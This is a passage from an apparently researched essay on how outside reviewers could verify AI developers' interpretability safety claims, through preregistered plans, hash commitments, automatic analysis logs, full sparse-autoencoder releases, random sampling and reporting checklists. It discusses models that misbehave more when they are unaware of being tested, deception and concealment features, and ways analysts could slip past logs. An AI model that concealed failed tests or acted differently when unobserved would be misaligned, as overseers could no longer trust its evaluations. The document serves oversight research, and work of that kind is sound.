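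Registration may not explain the whole fall. Standard treatment had also improved, which left new drugs less room to add benefit. Kaplan and Irvin found no matching change in the use of placebos, and industry funding was unrelated to the results, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause. Maziarz also notes in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that ClinicalTrials.gov at first required few details about a trial and none about its main outcome.

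Comparing plans with publications gives more direct evidence. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan and colleagues (2004) obtained the protocols of 102 trials approved by Danish ethics committees. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome by publication. When Chan and colleagues asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes out, 42 of the 49 who answered said they had not, despite clear evidence that they had. A reviewer who relied on asking the researchers would therefore have missed most of the omissions.

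A filed plan helps only if somebody checks the paper against it. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals against their registrations or protocols. Of these, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter. On average, a paper added 5.4 outcomes without declaring them as new. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

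Psychology went further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Part of the gap may be due to what was tested, since more than half of the registered reports were replications, often of findings that people already doubted, and researchers may save the format for riskier ideas. But only half of the registered reports that were not replications had positive results.

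Preregistration is weaker without a journal's commitment. *Comparing Dream to Reality* (Claesen et al., 2021) examined 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely. One disclosed all its deviations, and nine disclosed none. A reviewer who saw the badge but did not read the plan would have learned very little about whether the study had followed it.

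More null results were a sign of progress in these fields, but a developer often wants a null result. Economists sometimes want one too, and Maziarz cites evidence that they report tests selectively when they do. A safety plan therefore has to state the smallest increase that would matter and show that the test could detect it.

### Two AI studies with plans

Gringras (2026) preregistered such a limit for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested whether scaffolds, the software that turns a chatbot into an agent, change a model's scores on safety tests. The plan, filed in a public registry, the Open Science Framework, counted a change as negligible if the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 percentage points in either direction. Across 60,112 scored responses, two scaffolds each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the limit. A third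 lowered it by 7.3 points, probably in part because it split up the questions and dropped most of the multiple-choice options. Without the limit, Gringras could have called the 0.8-point drops either significant or trivial.

The plan also made failed predictions visible. Only one of four specific predictions held. For example, Gringras had expected no change on a test of truthfulness, but the third scaffold cut the score from 83.5% to 64.2%.

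The paper includes a nine-entry log comparing the plan with what happened. Four entries are marked as resolved, which suggests that an earlier version of the study departed from the plan and a later version returned to it. Changes in the other entries include a sixth model, a different statistical method and a much smaller robustness analysis. Gringras had planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications but ran 18 in the main analysis and 384 in an exploratory one.

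The registered items for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) turned out to be factual questions about AI. Gringras replaced them through an addendum after early data collection had begun, and kept the old items as a control. This was the right scientific decision, but the only prediction that held was about sycophancy and used the replacement items. A sceptical reviewer should therefore compare the addendum's date with the date of the first results.

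Gringras also registered a follow-up that was supposed to use new items, but it reused 600 items from the main study and skipped the registered statistical tests. Gringras discloses both changes and calls the results descriptive. The registered plan would have let a reviewer detect the changes even without that disclosure.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical pass marks for an account of how a tiny network keeps track of nested brackets, much as Mahale had set a 20% limit for his flip rate. McCann first tested the account on the network it came from, then on four others trained with different seeds.

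| What the account must match | Pass mark | Original network | Four other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (average gap) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three of four pass |
| Weights (largest squared error) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Effects of altering parts (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Effects of disabling parts (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

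The first result missed its pass mark by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported the miss instead of loosening the mark.

The other three passes on the original network mean very little, because McCann's changes to the planned methods left three of the four tests unable to fail. The planned method for predicting the effect of altering each part gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with one whose predictions are mathematically identical to the measured effects, apart from small numerical errors. McCann had also planned to compare the network with a separately written program, but instead compared it with a simplified copy of itself.

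McCann explains this clearly, calls the passes trivial and treats the results on the other networks as the real test. Yet McCann also describes a change to the training recipe as the project's "one deviation" from its plan. A reviewer who checked only the pass marks would have found all four unchanged. A plan therefore has to specify how the analyst will calculate each number, as well as its pass mark. McCann refers to the original plan as a position piece, so a reviewer would also need a dated copy of it to confirm which choices came first.

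### A registration for one claim

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes registering the plan in two stages, to address practitioners' objection that methods change too fast to be fixed in advance. Before training a model, researchers register the question, the data and the measure of success. After building the model but before evaluating it on the test data, they register its final settings, any changes to the first plan and whether they have already seen the test data.

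Six PhD students tried this template on a survey about teenage depression. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing alternatives. Three said they would respond to a poor test result with steps that involved going back to the test data. Six students are too few to give a reliable rate, but their answers suggest that somebody other than the developer should hold the test prompts.

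An interpretability team could work the same way, exploring freely on old prompts and then filing its final plan before it receives new prompts. The invented plan below concerns the claim that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested raises its misbehaviour rate by less than 5 percentage points.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The release candidate, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights; repeat the test if the released version differs |
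| Layer | Steer at layers 30, 40 and 50 of 60, one at a time, at strength 0.1; read features at layer 52 |
| Dictionary | Two SAEs with 262,144 features each, trained with different seeds; awareness features listed by number |
| Threshold | A feature counts as active above 4.0; also report results at 2.0 and 8.0 |
| Prompts | 4,000 from an outside group, delivered after filing; 1,000 assigned at random to each steered layer and 1,000 to no steering |
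| Misbehaviour | A named judge model with its exact instructions; refusals and broken outputs reported separately |
| Controls | The judge catches at least 170 of 200 planted cases; awareness features activate on at least 170 of 200 prompts that announce a test; steering deactivates them in at least 170 of 200 cases where they were active; irrelevant vectors run for comparison |
| Decision rule | The measured rise is below 3 points at every layer, allowing for chance; if any control fails, the result is inconclusive |
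| Stopping | Run every trial before looking at any results |
| History | Every layer, threshold and prompt set tried before filing |
| Deviations log | Date, change, reason, who had seen which results, and the result under the original plan |

The limit is 3 points rather than 5 because steering and detection are imperfect. If each works in 80% of cases, a true rise of 5 points appears as 5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2 points. The controls require 170 of 200, or 85%, because a score that high is reasonable evidence that the true share is at least 80%.

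To allow for chance, the rule uses the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

$$(\hat p_1-\hat p_0)+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)+\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n}} < 0.03$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the measured misbehaviour rates with and without steering, and $n$ is 1,000. Suppose the judge finds 52 cases without steering. If it finds 61 with steering, the upper end is 2.6 points and the claim passes. If it finds 75, the upper end is 4.1 points and the claim fails, even though the measured rise is only 2.3 points. In that case the developer would have to report that the test did not support the claim.

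If steering changes nothing and the misbehaviour rate is 5%, the claim passes at any given layer about 92% of the time and at all three roughly 80% of the time. Adding layers makes the claim harder to support if every layer must pass, but easier if the developer can choose which layer to report. Vaccaro recommends registering a whole set of specifications along with a rule for combining their results, as this plan does.

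The list of fields also helps the developer notice its own choices. Maziarz describes a study of researchers running a registered Dutch trial. The researchers made some decisions without realizing there were alternatives, so they could not have registered those choices.

### Exploring first and registering afterwards

A developer could privately run every specification, pick the one with the best result, and then file a plan for it. Vaccaro accepts that nothing prevents this. Researchers using the proposed template are asked how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and must state that data collection has not begun. This would make lying riskier for the developer, but the reviewer would still depend on the developer's word, and most of the researchers that Chan and colleagues questioned gave wrong answers.

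Prompts drawn after filing are a better defence, because the developer cannot have seen results on them before filing. If its chosen specification looked clean only by luck, it probably won't look clean on the new prompts. Under the plan above, a model with a true rise of 5 points would pass at a given layer less than 5% of the time, provided that steering and the judge each work in 80% of cases.

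The outside group has to keep the prompts secret or write them after the developer files its preregistration. If the developer already has a public pool of 20,000 prompts, it can run them all before filing, so it would already know the results for any 4,000 drawn at random afterwards.

New prompts do not help if the developer's exploration has found a blind specification. Suppose steering at one layer works in only 10% of trials. A true rise of 5 points would then appear as 0.4 points, and the claim would pass at that layer about 83% of the time on new prompts. The steering control should catch this, but it might not if steering suppresses the model's reaction to an explicit announcement of a test and not its reaction to subtler cues. The outside group should therefore also write some control prompts that only hint at a test.

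### Filing many plans and revealing one

Hofman and colleagues note that some registries let researchers keep a registered plan private until they choose to release it. A developer could file 12 private plans and reveal only the one that worked. If the 12 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 46%.

Developers may have good reasons to keep a plan private, since it could reveal an unreleased model or help someone evade a detector. A hashed timestamp lets a developer prove that a plan existed on a certain date without revealing it. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to write a second file that produces the same one. The developer publishes

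$$c = H(p \,\Vert\, r)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $p$ is the plan, $r$ is a long random number and $\Vert$ means that one follows the other. Without $r$, an outsider could hash every likely combination of layer and threshold until one matched. When the developer later releases $p$ and $r$, anyone can recompute $c$ and confirm that the plan has not changed. The date is only reliable if the developer publishes $c$ somewhere it cannot alter afterwards.

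A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but it does not show how many other files the developer hashed or whether it had already run the experiment.

If a developer deposited its plans with a third party, the third party could keep them confidential, number them, and publish how many the developer had filed for each model and claim. If a system card reported only the results of plan 7 of 12, a reviewer would know to ask about the other 11. The third party could also agree to release every plan on a fixed date, even if the developer hadn't published the results. A developer could still run experiments without filing a plan, but a reviewer could treat the results as exploratory.

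The third party should also reject vague plans. If a plan specifies only "an appropriate threshold", the developer can choose any row of the threshold table after seeing the data, and a reviewer would find no deviation. A reasonable standard for acceptance is that a different analyst could run the test without asking the developer anything, as in the worked plan.

### Two philosophical doubts

Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that the value of a plan depends on what makes a test severe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that a claim has passed a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. Unreported tests matter on this view. If a researcher registers three tests with a 5% error rate each and reports only the one that succeeded, the chance of a false finding is about 14%. A reviewer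 can find the two missing tests by comparing the report with the plan.

Karl Popper's measure of severity, in Rubin's account, does not depend on how the researcher chose the evidence:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)}$$

Here $e$ is the evidence, $h$ is the hypothesis and $b$ is background knowledge. A test is severe if the hypothesis makes the evidence much more likely than it would otherwise be. The formula does not include the researcher's reasons for picking that evidence. Popper relied on rival scientists to find the mistakes.

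Severity does not account for unpublished runs, as the weak version of the steering experiment shows. In that experiment, a misbehaving model has a 36% chance of a clean run of 50 trials. Suppose a well-behaved model always produces one. If a reviewer starts with even odds between the two, the overall chance of a clean run is 68%, and its severity is 1/0.68, or about 1.5. The severity is the same if the developer made 12 runs and published only a clean one. But over 12 independent runs, the misbehaving model has a 99.6% chance of producing at least one clean run. A reviewer who knew that the developer had made 12 runs would therefore learn almost nothing from the published one.

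Rubin would answer that runs at other layers test other hypotheses. That answer works for a claim as narrow as "steering at layer 20 produced no misbehaviour". But developers usually want to make a claim about the whole model, and all 12 runs are relevant to that claim. Popper's rival scientists would also need access to the model's activations to criticise the test properly.

Rubin's other argument is a stronger objection to preregistration. Most advocates allow researchers to depart from a plan for good reasons, but changing the analysis after seeing the data brings back Gelman and Loken's forking paths, so the error rate is unknown again. Reporting results under both the original and revised plans largely solves this, because the original analysis keeps its error rate. McCann did this by publishing the poor correlations from the abandoned method. Reporting both results does not help when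 the original plan tested the wrong thing, as Gringras's sycophancy items did.

Maziarz doubts that even a perfect plan, followed exactly, would be enough. When results depend on small choices, an experienced researcher can often guess which design will give the desired answer and register that one, a practice Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". For example, a drug company can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. The argument mainly concerns fields where many teams compete to publish something new. Developers are not in that situation, but they also know their tools well. A developer could register a small dictionary because small dictionaries tend to lack the features that cause concern, and a reviewer would find no departure from the plan.

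A reviewer could counter this by choosing the specification. The developer would file a list of layers, dictionary sizes and thresholds it considers defensible, and the reviewer would pick several at random after the plan was final. The developer could still omit inconvenient options, but the list would be public, so other researchers could object to omissions before anyone knew the results.

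## What full feature releases, analysis logs and random samples would let a reviewer detect

A reviewer can choose the layer, dictionary or threshold for a test only if the developer provides what is needed to run it. A full feature release provides part of this by including every feature in a dictionary, along with its activation data. In April, Anthropic described features from three monitoring episodes without giving the dictionary's size, so readers could not tell what fraction of its features they had seen.

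### What a usable release contains

| Item | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every feature's weights, numbered without gaps | Run the dictionary on new texts and measure its reconstruction error |
| Texts from every band of each feature's activation, including zero, with the share of texts in each band | Estimate precision and sensitivity at different thresholds |
| The source of those texts | Check whether a label holds in another collection |
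| Labels, who or what wrote them, and the texts the labeller saw | Find labels based on a handful of examples |
| Layer, dictionary size, sparsity, seed, training data and code version | Train a second dictionary the same way |
| Every other dictionary trained on the model | See whether a finding depends on the dictionary the developer reported |

The texts have to cover the whole range because a feature's strongest examples often look cleaner than the rest. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes a dictionary design with fewer parameters, prints other useful details for each feature it displays, including how closely the feature matches any in an ordinary SAE and whether it activates about equally often in two halves of the data. One of the displayed features it classes as "incoherent" activated at almost the same rate in both halves (a ratio of 0.995), so a feature can be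 very consistent and still have no meaning that anyone can name.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) sets a good standard for reporting training settings. Its code specifies the exact version of every model, SAE, dataset and software library in the experiments.

Google DeepMind has come closest among developers to a full release. *Gemma Scope* (2024) noted that many earlier dictionaries came from proprietary models, which made them harder for outsiders to build on, and released SAEs for every layer of two open models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did the same for five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has at least 12 SAEs, covering three places in the layer, two dictionary sizes and two sparsity levels. Four layers of each model also have dictionaries of about a million features and some repeat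 runs with different seeds. Readers can check whether a finding holds in the next layer or a bigger dictionary without requesting anything from Google.

Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce that release, but a reviewer needs far less. If a developer keeps 200 texts of 100 tokens for each of 10 million features, and stores each token in four bytes and its activation in two, the collection takes up 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

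A developer could also remove awkward features and renumber the rest. If those features were rarely active, the average reconstruction error would barely change, so a reviewer might not notice. A reviewer could detect later removals if the developer published a hash of the complete dictionary as soon as training ended.

### Public release and confidential access

Anyone can download Gemma 3, run a text through it and compute its features. An SAE for a closed model is of little use without the model's activations, so a reviewer needs to run prompts on the developer's systems and read the activations under a confidentiality agreement.

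In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that the developer supply a probe, an experiment that alters the model's components, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The reviewer would reproduce all three inside a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment that keeps the model's weights hidden. Both sides would agree on a limit on computing time, such as one day on one high-end chip, and the reviewer would publish the outcome whatever it is. They think probes and smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of tests is out of reach for models above about 400 billion.

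In this design, the reviewer controls the test prompts but runs the developer's code on a probe the developer chose, and would not learn how many other probes the developer had tried. The computing limit is partly meant to stop reviewers from running tests until one fails, but it also limits how much they can search for something the developer missed.

### What random samples can test

Suppose a developer claims that its features usually have accurate labels. If $K$ of the $N$ features in a dictionary have bad labels, and a reviewer draws $n$ features at random, the chance of finding at least one bad label is

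$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^n$$

If 1% of the labels are bad, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But one bad label does not refute a claim about most labels, so the reviewer should estimate the error rate. If the developer says that 90% of labels are accurate and the reviewer finds 60 bad ones in 300, the error rate is about 20%, give or take 4.5 percentage points, and the developer's figure is too high.

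The number of draws needed grows quickly as the features of interest become rarer. The table assumes a dictionary of 10 million features and five minutes to read each feature drawn.

| Features of interest | Draws for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1%) | 300 | 25 hours |
| 10,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1,000 (0.01%) | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 20 (0.0002%) | 1.5 million | 125,000 hours |

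In the last row, a developer releases the whole dictionary but leaves 20 relevant features out of its safety report, such as features for concealing a failed test. One reader drawing features at random would need more than 60 years of full-time work to find one of the 20. Never drawing the same feature twice would only reduce the number of draws to about 1.4 million. A language model could read much faster, but automated scores for individual features are unreliable.

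A random sample of 300 features with no bad labels is still useful, because it makes a rate of bad labels above 1% unlikely. But 1% of this dictionary is 100,000 features, and the 20 that matter could all be among them. Random sampling can test a general claim about a dictionary, but the reviewer has to search for omitted features to find them.

### Searching with the reviewer's own prompts

The reviewer could write pairs of transcripts that match except that the model conceals a failed test in one and reports it in the other. One pass through the model and the SAE gives the strength of all 10 million features at once, so a few hundred transcripts are enough to search the whole dictionary. The reviewer then ranks the features by

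$$d_i = \left|\bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{conceal}}-\bar z_i^{\,\mathrm{report}}\right|$$

where the two terms are feature $i$'s average strengths in the two groups.

With so many features, some will match by chance. Suppose each one is active on a random 10% of texts and has nothing to do with concealment. About 500 of the 10 million would be active on at least six of ten concealing transcripts and none of ten honest ones. Repeating the test for those 500 on 20 new transcripts would leave, on average, 0.03 false matches. The reviewer should therefore hold back some transcripts for this second test.

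Searching the labels for "deception" is easier but a much weaker check. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which lying about a hidden role helps the player win, and examined Gemma Scope features during the lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. The only feature that activated reliably was labelled "secrecy in interactions", so a reviewer searching for "deception" would have missed it.

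The study is small and preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. The labels may also be accurate. A feature that activates on stories about betrayal can deserve the label "deception" and still stay inactive while a model tells a lie in a few plain words. But a developer that reported only that the feature was inactive would falsely reassure readers, and searching the feature labels would not correct that impression.

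DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and ranked features by how much their average strength differed between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. Plots of the activations separated the two groups. The researchers think this separation reflects how the model makes ethical decisions, but the top features had labels such as securities regulation and financial transactions. Those features may just have tracked how much each text was about placing an order. Comparing closely matched transcripts would help rule that out.

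A search through an SAE can also fail because the dictionary has no feature for the concept. A reviewer with access to the raw activations can avoid this problem by training a probe on them directly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared the two approaches on Gemma 2 27B, using one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Deception classifiers built on SAE features generally did as well as those built on raw activations or slightly worse, although some SAE-based ones did better when the model was under pressure to cause harm. A reviewer with only the features would therefore have lost little in that experiment. However, the developer chooses the dictionary, and a reviewer might lose more with a smaller one.

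### Work the developer abandoned

A release should list the dictionaries a developer trained but did not report, but a reviewer cannot confirm from the files that the list is complete. According to the page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical report lists all the SAEs the team trained. The report also mentions an earlier setup for the multi-layer dictionaries, which the team dropped because it selected redundant features, but the table of dictionaries has no entry for those attempts. This is ordinary engineering, and Google was not using the dictionaries to defend a safety claim, but it shows that a list described as complete can leave out trial runs.

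An abandoned dictionary can contain very different features from the published one. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with five seeds on several models, the share of features common to two runs ranged from about 6% to just over 70%, depending on the model and layer. Where few features are shared, a developer could train two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, find a worrying feature in one, and release every feature of the other.

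Layers and prompt sets can go unreported in the same way. If a developer tries a probe at ten layers and releases complete data only for layer 30, a reviewer can reproduce that result exactly but learn nothing about the other nine layers.

### An automatic log of every run

To find abandoned work, a reviewer needs a log that the analysts do not write themselves. The developer's computing system could add an entry whenever someone extracts activations, trains an SAE or a probe, or applies steering. Each entry would include the time, model snapshot, layer, settings, prompt set, code version and result. The reviewer could then compare the log with the runs in the report. Some runs missing from the report may have been crashes or software tests, so a large number of them is a reason to ask questions rather than proof of selective reporting.

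The developer has to run the logging software, but an outside auditor or regulator should hold something that makes later edits visible. A chain of hashes would do this:

$$c_t = H(e_t \,\Vert\, c_{t-1})$$

Here $e_t$ is entry number $t$, and its hash $c_t$ also depends on the hash of the entry before it. Deleting or changing an old entry therefore changes every hash that follows, so if the developer sends the latest hash to the auditor every day, the auditor can detect the change during a review. The auditor doesn't need to see the entries at any other time. If it also holds the developer's filed plans, it can check that each planned test ran and look for unplanned tests.

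An analyst could get around the log in several ways:

- Copy the activations to another machine. At 10,000 numbers per token and two bytes per number, a million tokens take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. The log should therefore record every export of activations.
- Run one logged analysis, then try different thresholds by looking at the saved results. This leaves no new entries, although the reviewer can try other thresholds on the same results.
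- Experiment on an older snapshot or a similar model outside the logging system, then run only the best specification on the model under review.
- Bury the important runs among thousands of trivial ones.

Training a large SAE uses enough computing time to appear in the company's usage records, which the auditor could compare with the log. Fitting a probe to saved activations may take only minutes, so it might not stand out in those records. A log is therefore much better evidence about abandoned SAEs than about abandoned probes or thresholds. It also cannot capture Gelman and Loken's forking paths, where researchers run only one analysis but would have chosen a different one if the data had been different.

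### The EU's random-sample rule

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer's report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation (Measure 7.3). The report must also include any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk. The EU's AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples.

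Five random samples can reliably reveal only very common problems. If 5% of transcripts show misbehaviour, five random ones will include a case only 23% of the time. For a 95% chance of including one, the misbehaviour would have to occur in about 45% of transcripts. The AI Office's power to ask for more samples is therefore more useful than the minimum. The measure doesn't specify who draws the samples, so a developer could keep redrawing until it got five clean ones. To prevent this, the developer could number all the transcripts, publish a hash of the list, and then let the AI Office choose the numbers.

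It is unclear how far the rule covers interpretability. The European Commission's Code defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, and says that evaluation teams should have access to activations where appropriate. But its examples of evaluations include question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming, and its examples of samples are completions, generations and trajectories, which all record what a model wrote or did. The meaning of "evaluation" is also contested. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes a narrow view of evaluation that focuses on tests of the model and its outputs or behaviours.

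A steering experiment like Anthropic's probably falls under the rule, because it measures the model's tendency to misbehave and produces transcripts. The AI Office could ask for a random sample of the transcripts. Findings from SAE monitoring are a harder case, because a developer could argue that a feature's activation is not an output. Even on a broad reading, the rule would cover samples from an evaluation but would not require a developer to release a whole feature dictionary.

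A neighbouring provision might do more against selective reporting. It requires "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", which should include all 12 steering runs if they test the same risk, but the developer makes the first judgement about relevance. The Code also requires developers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years and to track key decisions, but it does not require an automatic log. Its security measures include a registry of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, which an auditor could use to see which machines should be writing to such a log.

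The AI Office receives the full report, except for any redactions that national security law requires, and the public receives at most a summary. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for information and access to models, apply from 2 August 2026.

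### What disclosure costs

Developers can reasonably object that publishing some of this material would expose trade secrets. Example texts can reveal what a developer trained on, and an SAE's weights reveal the length of the model's activation vectors. The objection is much weaker for basic SAE settings, because withholding them for a newer model protects little that a competitor could use. Google published the dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and learning rate for its Gemma 3 SAEs, and Anthropic gave the size of its largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

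The security risks of disclosure depend on who has the model. Seth and Sankarapu warn that the methods for auditing a model's refusals could also help someone find and disable the components that produce them. An attacker needs the weights to disable those components, so publishing a refusal feature is riskier for an open model, or for a closed one whose weights later leak. Even without the weights, a user could learn what wording to avoid from a monitoring system's example texts. A developer has good reason to keep those texts and the exact threshold for flagging confidential while the system is in use.

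A feature's example texts may also reveal private information from user conversations, such as somebody's medical history. McDougall and colleagues used prompts from two public chat datasets to adapt their SAEs to chat models. A developer could likewise take its published examples from public or invented text. Features that activate mainly in real use would then have poor examples, so a reviewer bound by confidentiality may need to see some real conversations with the names removed.

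Reviewer time is probably the tightest limit. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. One developer reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator was between three and five weeks. In 20 eight-hour days, a reviewer who did nothing else could read 1,920 features at five minutes each. A reviewer would do better to spend about three days on 300 random features and most of the remaining time searching with new prompts. The same developer did not log or keep evaluators' inputs and outputs, which prevents it from learning the prompts and preparing for them next time. A log of the developer's analyses should leave out the reviewer's prompts for the same reason.

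Someone also has to check that the files exist and work. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a 2006 study of an economics journal that required authors to share their data. The journal's archive had entries for only 68 of the 266 articles that should have been in it, and other researchers could replicate only 14 of 62 empirical studies.

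## What reporting checklists would let a reviewer detect

A reviewer who has the filed plan, the log and the full set of features can still overlook a measurement the developer never made, such as how the result changes at the next layer. A reporting checklist is a standard list of facts that every report must give, so a reviewer can see what is missing. Medical journals have used one for clinical trials since the 1990s, but interpretability researchers are still debating what theirs should contain.

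### Two explanations of one network

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue for shared guidelines partly because of a dispute between two peer-reviewed papers over how a tiny network performs a task. In the main version of the task, the network receives two shuffles of five objects and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such networks represent shuffles as matrices and combine the matrices. Stander and colleagues studied the same task and kind of network, and concluded in 2024 that the networks rely on cosets, which are families of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

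Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Both teams had overlooked this, and it largely reconciled their two accounts.

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning each into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy:

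$$V(\theta, G, \pi) \le \alpha_G(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $G$ is the set of shuffles, $\pi$ is the explanation and $\alpha_G(\theta)$ is the true accuracy. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, so an analyst can't get a high guarantee from a persuasive but false explanation. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the true accuracy in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. With the new explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks the researchers trained, and ran three times as fast as trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from either of the older explanations alone.

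Lan and colleagues blame the contradiction on inconsistent methods, which may be part of the cause. But fuller reporting would not have been enough, because neither team could have reported a structure it hadn't noticed. A rule requiring every explanation to be scored on a common test would have helped more, because readers would have seen from the scores that both accounts were incomplete. Developers would need a rougher test for language models, which are far larger than these networks and have too many possible inputs to test them all.

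### What the two proposals would require

Lan and colleagues pair common mistakes with guidelines for avoiding them. Analysts who show hand-picked examples should also test random or complete slices of the data and report the failures. Those who rely on an SAE feature should check that it reappears in other training runs and activates on the cases it is supposed to cover. Analysts should also follow up a probe's result with an experiment that alters the model, and run any method they use on a null model.

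A developer that followed these guidelines would avoid many of the problems with displayed examples and random seeds. But the guidelines don't specify how many training runs are enough or what failure rate is too high. Lan and colleagues say they are not trying to set specific rules and want researchers to work those out on a public platform where anyone can post replications and negative results. Their tables of guidelines also don't cover how many specifications the analyst tried. A developer could test its steering on diverse benchmarks, as they advise, and still publish only the cleanest of 12 versions.

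They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and their invented audit of a medical study shows how. The study claims to have found the components that a model uses to flag possible heart attacks. The auditors confirm the model version, the prompts and the baselines, and they reproduce the main results on new prompts. Only then do they notice that the study measured success by the probability of the word "urgent" alone. The better measure is the gap between the model's raw scores for the two answers:

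$$\Delta\ell = z(\text{urgent}) - z(\text{non-urgent}) = \ln\frac{p(\text{urgent})}{p(\text{non-urgent})}$$

Suppose restoring a component raises the probability of "urgent" from 10% to 20% but also raises "non-urgent" from 30% to 60%. This would count as a success in the study, even though the gap in log probability stays at −1.1 and "non-urgent" is still more likely. The study would have passed a checklist that only required it to state its metric.

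The second proposal is much broader. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on AI evaluation and sets out a framework that runs from an evaluation's design to its publication. The framework includes a plan filed in advance, a definition of the property tested and its scope, controls for evaluation awareness, and an account of what the results support. All of these would be useful for an interpretability finding.

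The public cards based on the framework are less demanding. Evaluators may leave fields blank, and the cards show the gaps without giving a grade. Reuel and colleagues left decisions made before a run to separate registries, because published reports rarely contain those decisions. The cards have a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection. This doesn't prove that no plans exist, because software fills in most fields and had a matching description for only 211 of the benchmarks.

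The cards are also designed for benchmark scores. For an ordinary test, the fields needed to repeat a result are the temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and the maximum output length. A developer could fill in both for a finding about a "deception" feature without reporting the layer or the dictionary size. 96.5% of results lacked at least one of the fields needed to repeat them. For the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outside group reported, the outside groups filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average, while the developers filled in 0.0%.

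### How checklists have performed

The best evidence comes from CONSORT, a checklist for randomised clinical trials introduced in 1996. The systematic review *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting* covered 50 studies of 16,222 trials and compared journals that endorsed the checklist with journals that did not on 27 outcomes. These were the 22 checklist items, four details about blinding and a total score (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012, *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*). Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, though only seven differences were statistically significant. The largest gain was for allocation concealment, the steps that stop staff from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to report it.

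Journals that endorse CONSORT may be more careful anyway, and the review calls the validity of its studies questionable. Changes over time also suggest that CONSORT improves reporting. *Completeness of reporting of randomised controlled trials* scored 177 stroke trials on a shortened version of the checklist. The average rose from 4.9 in 1997–2000 to 5.8 in 2001–2009 and 6.8 in 2010–2016, and the later periods each followed a revision of CONSORT. However, the first period came after the original checklist, so there is no baseline from before CONSORT, and other research standards may have improved over the same years.

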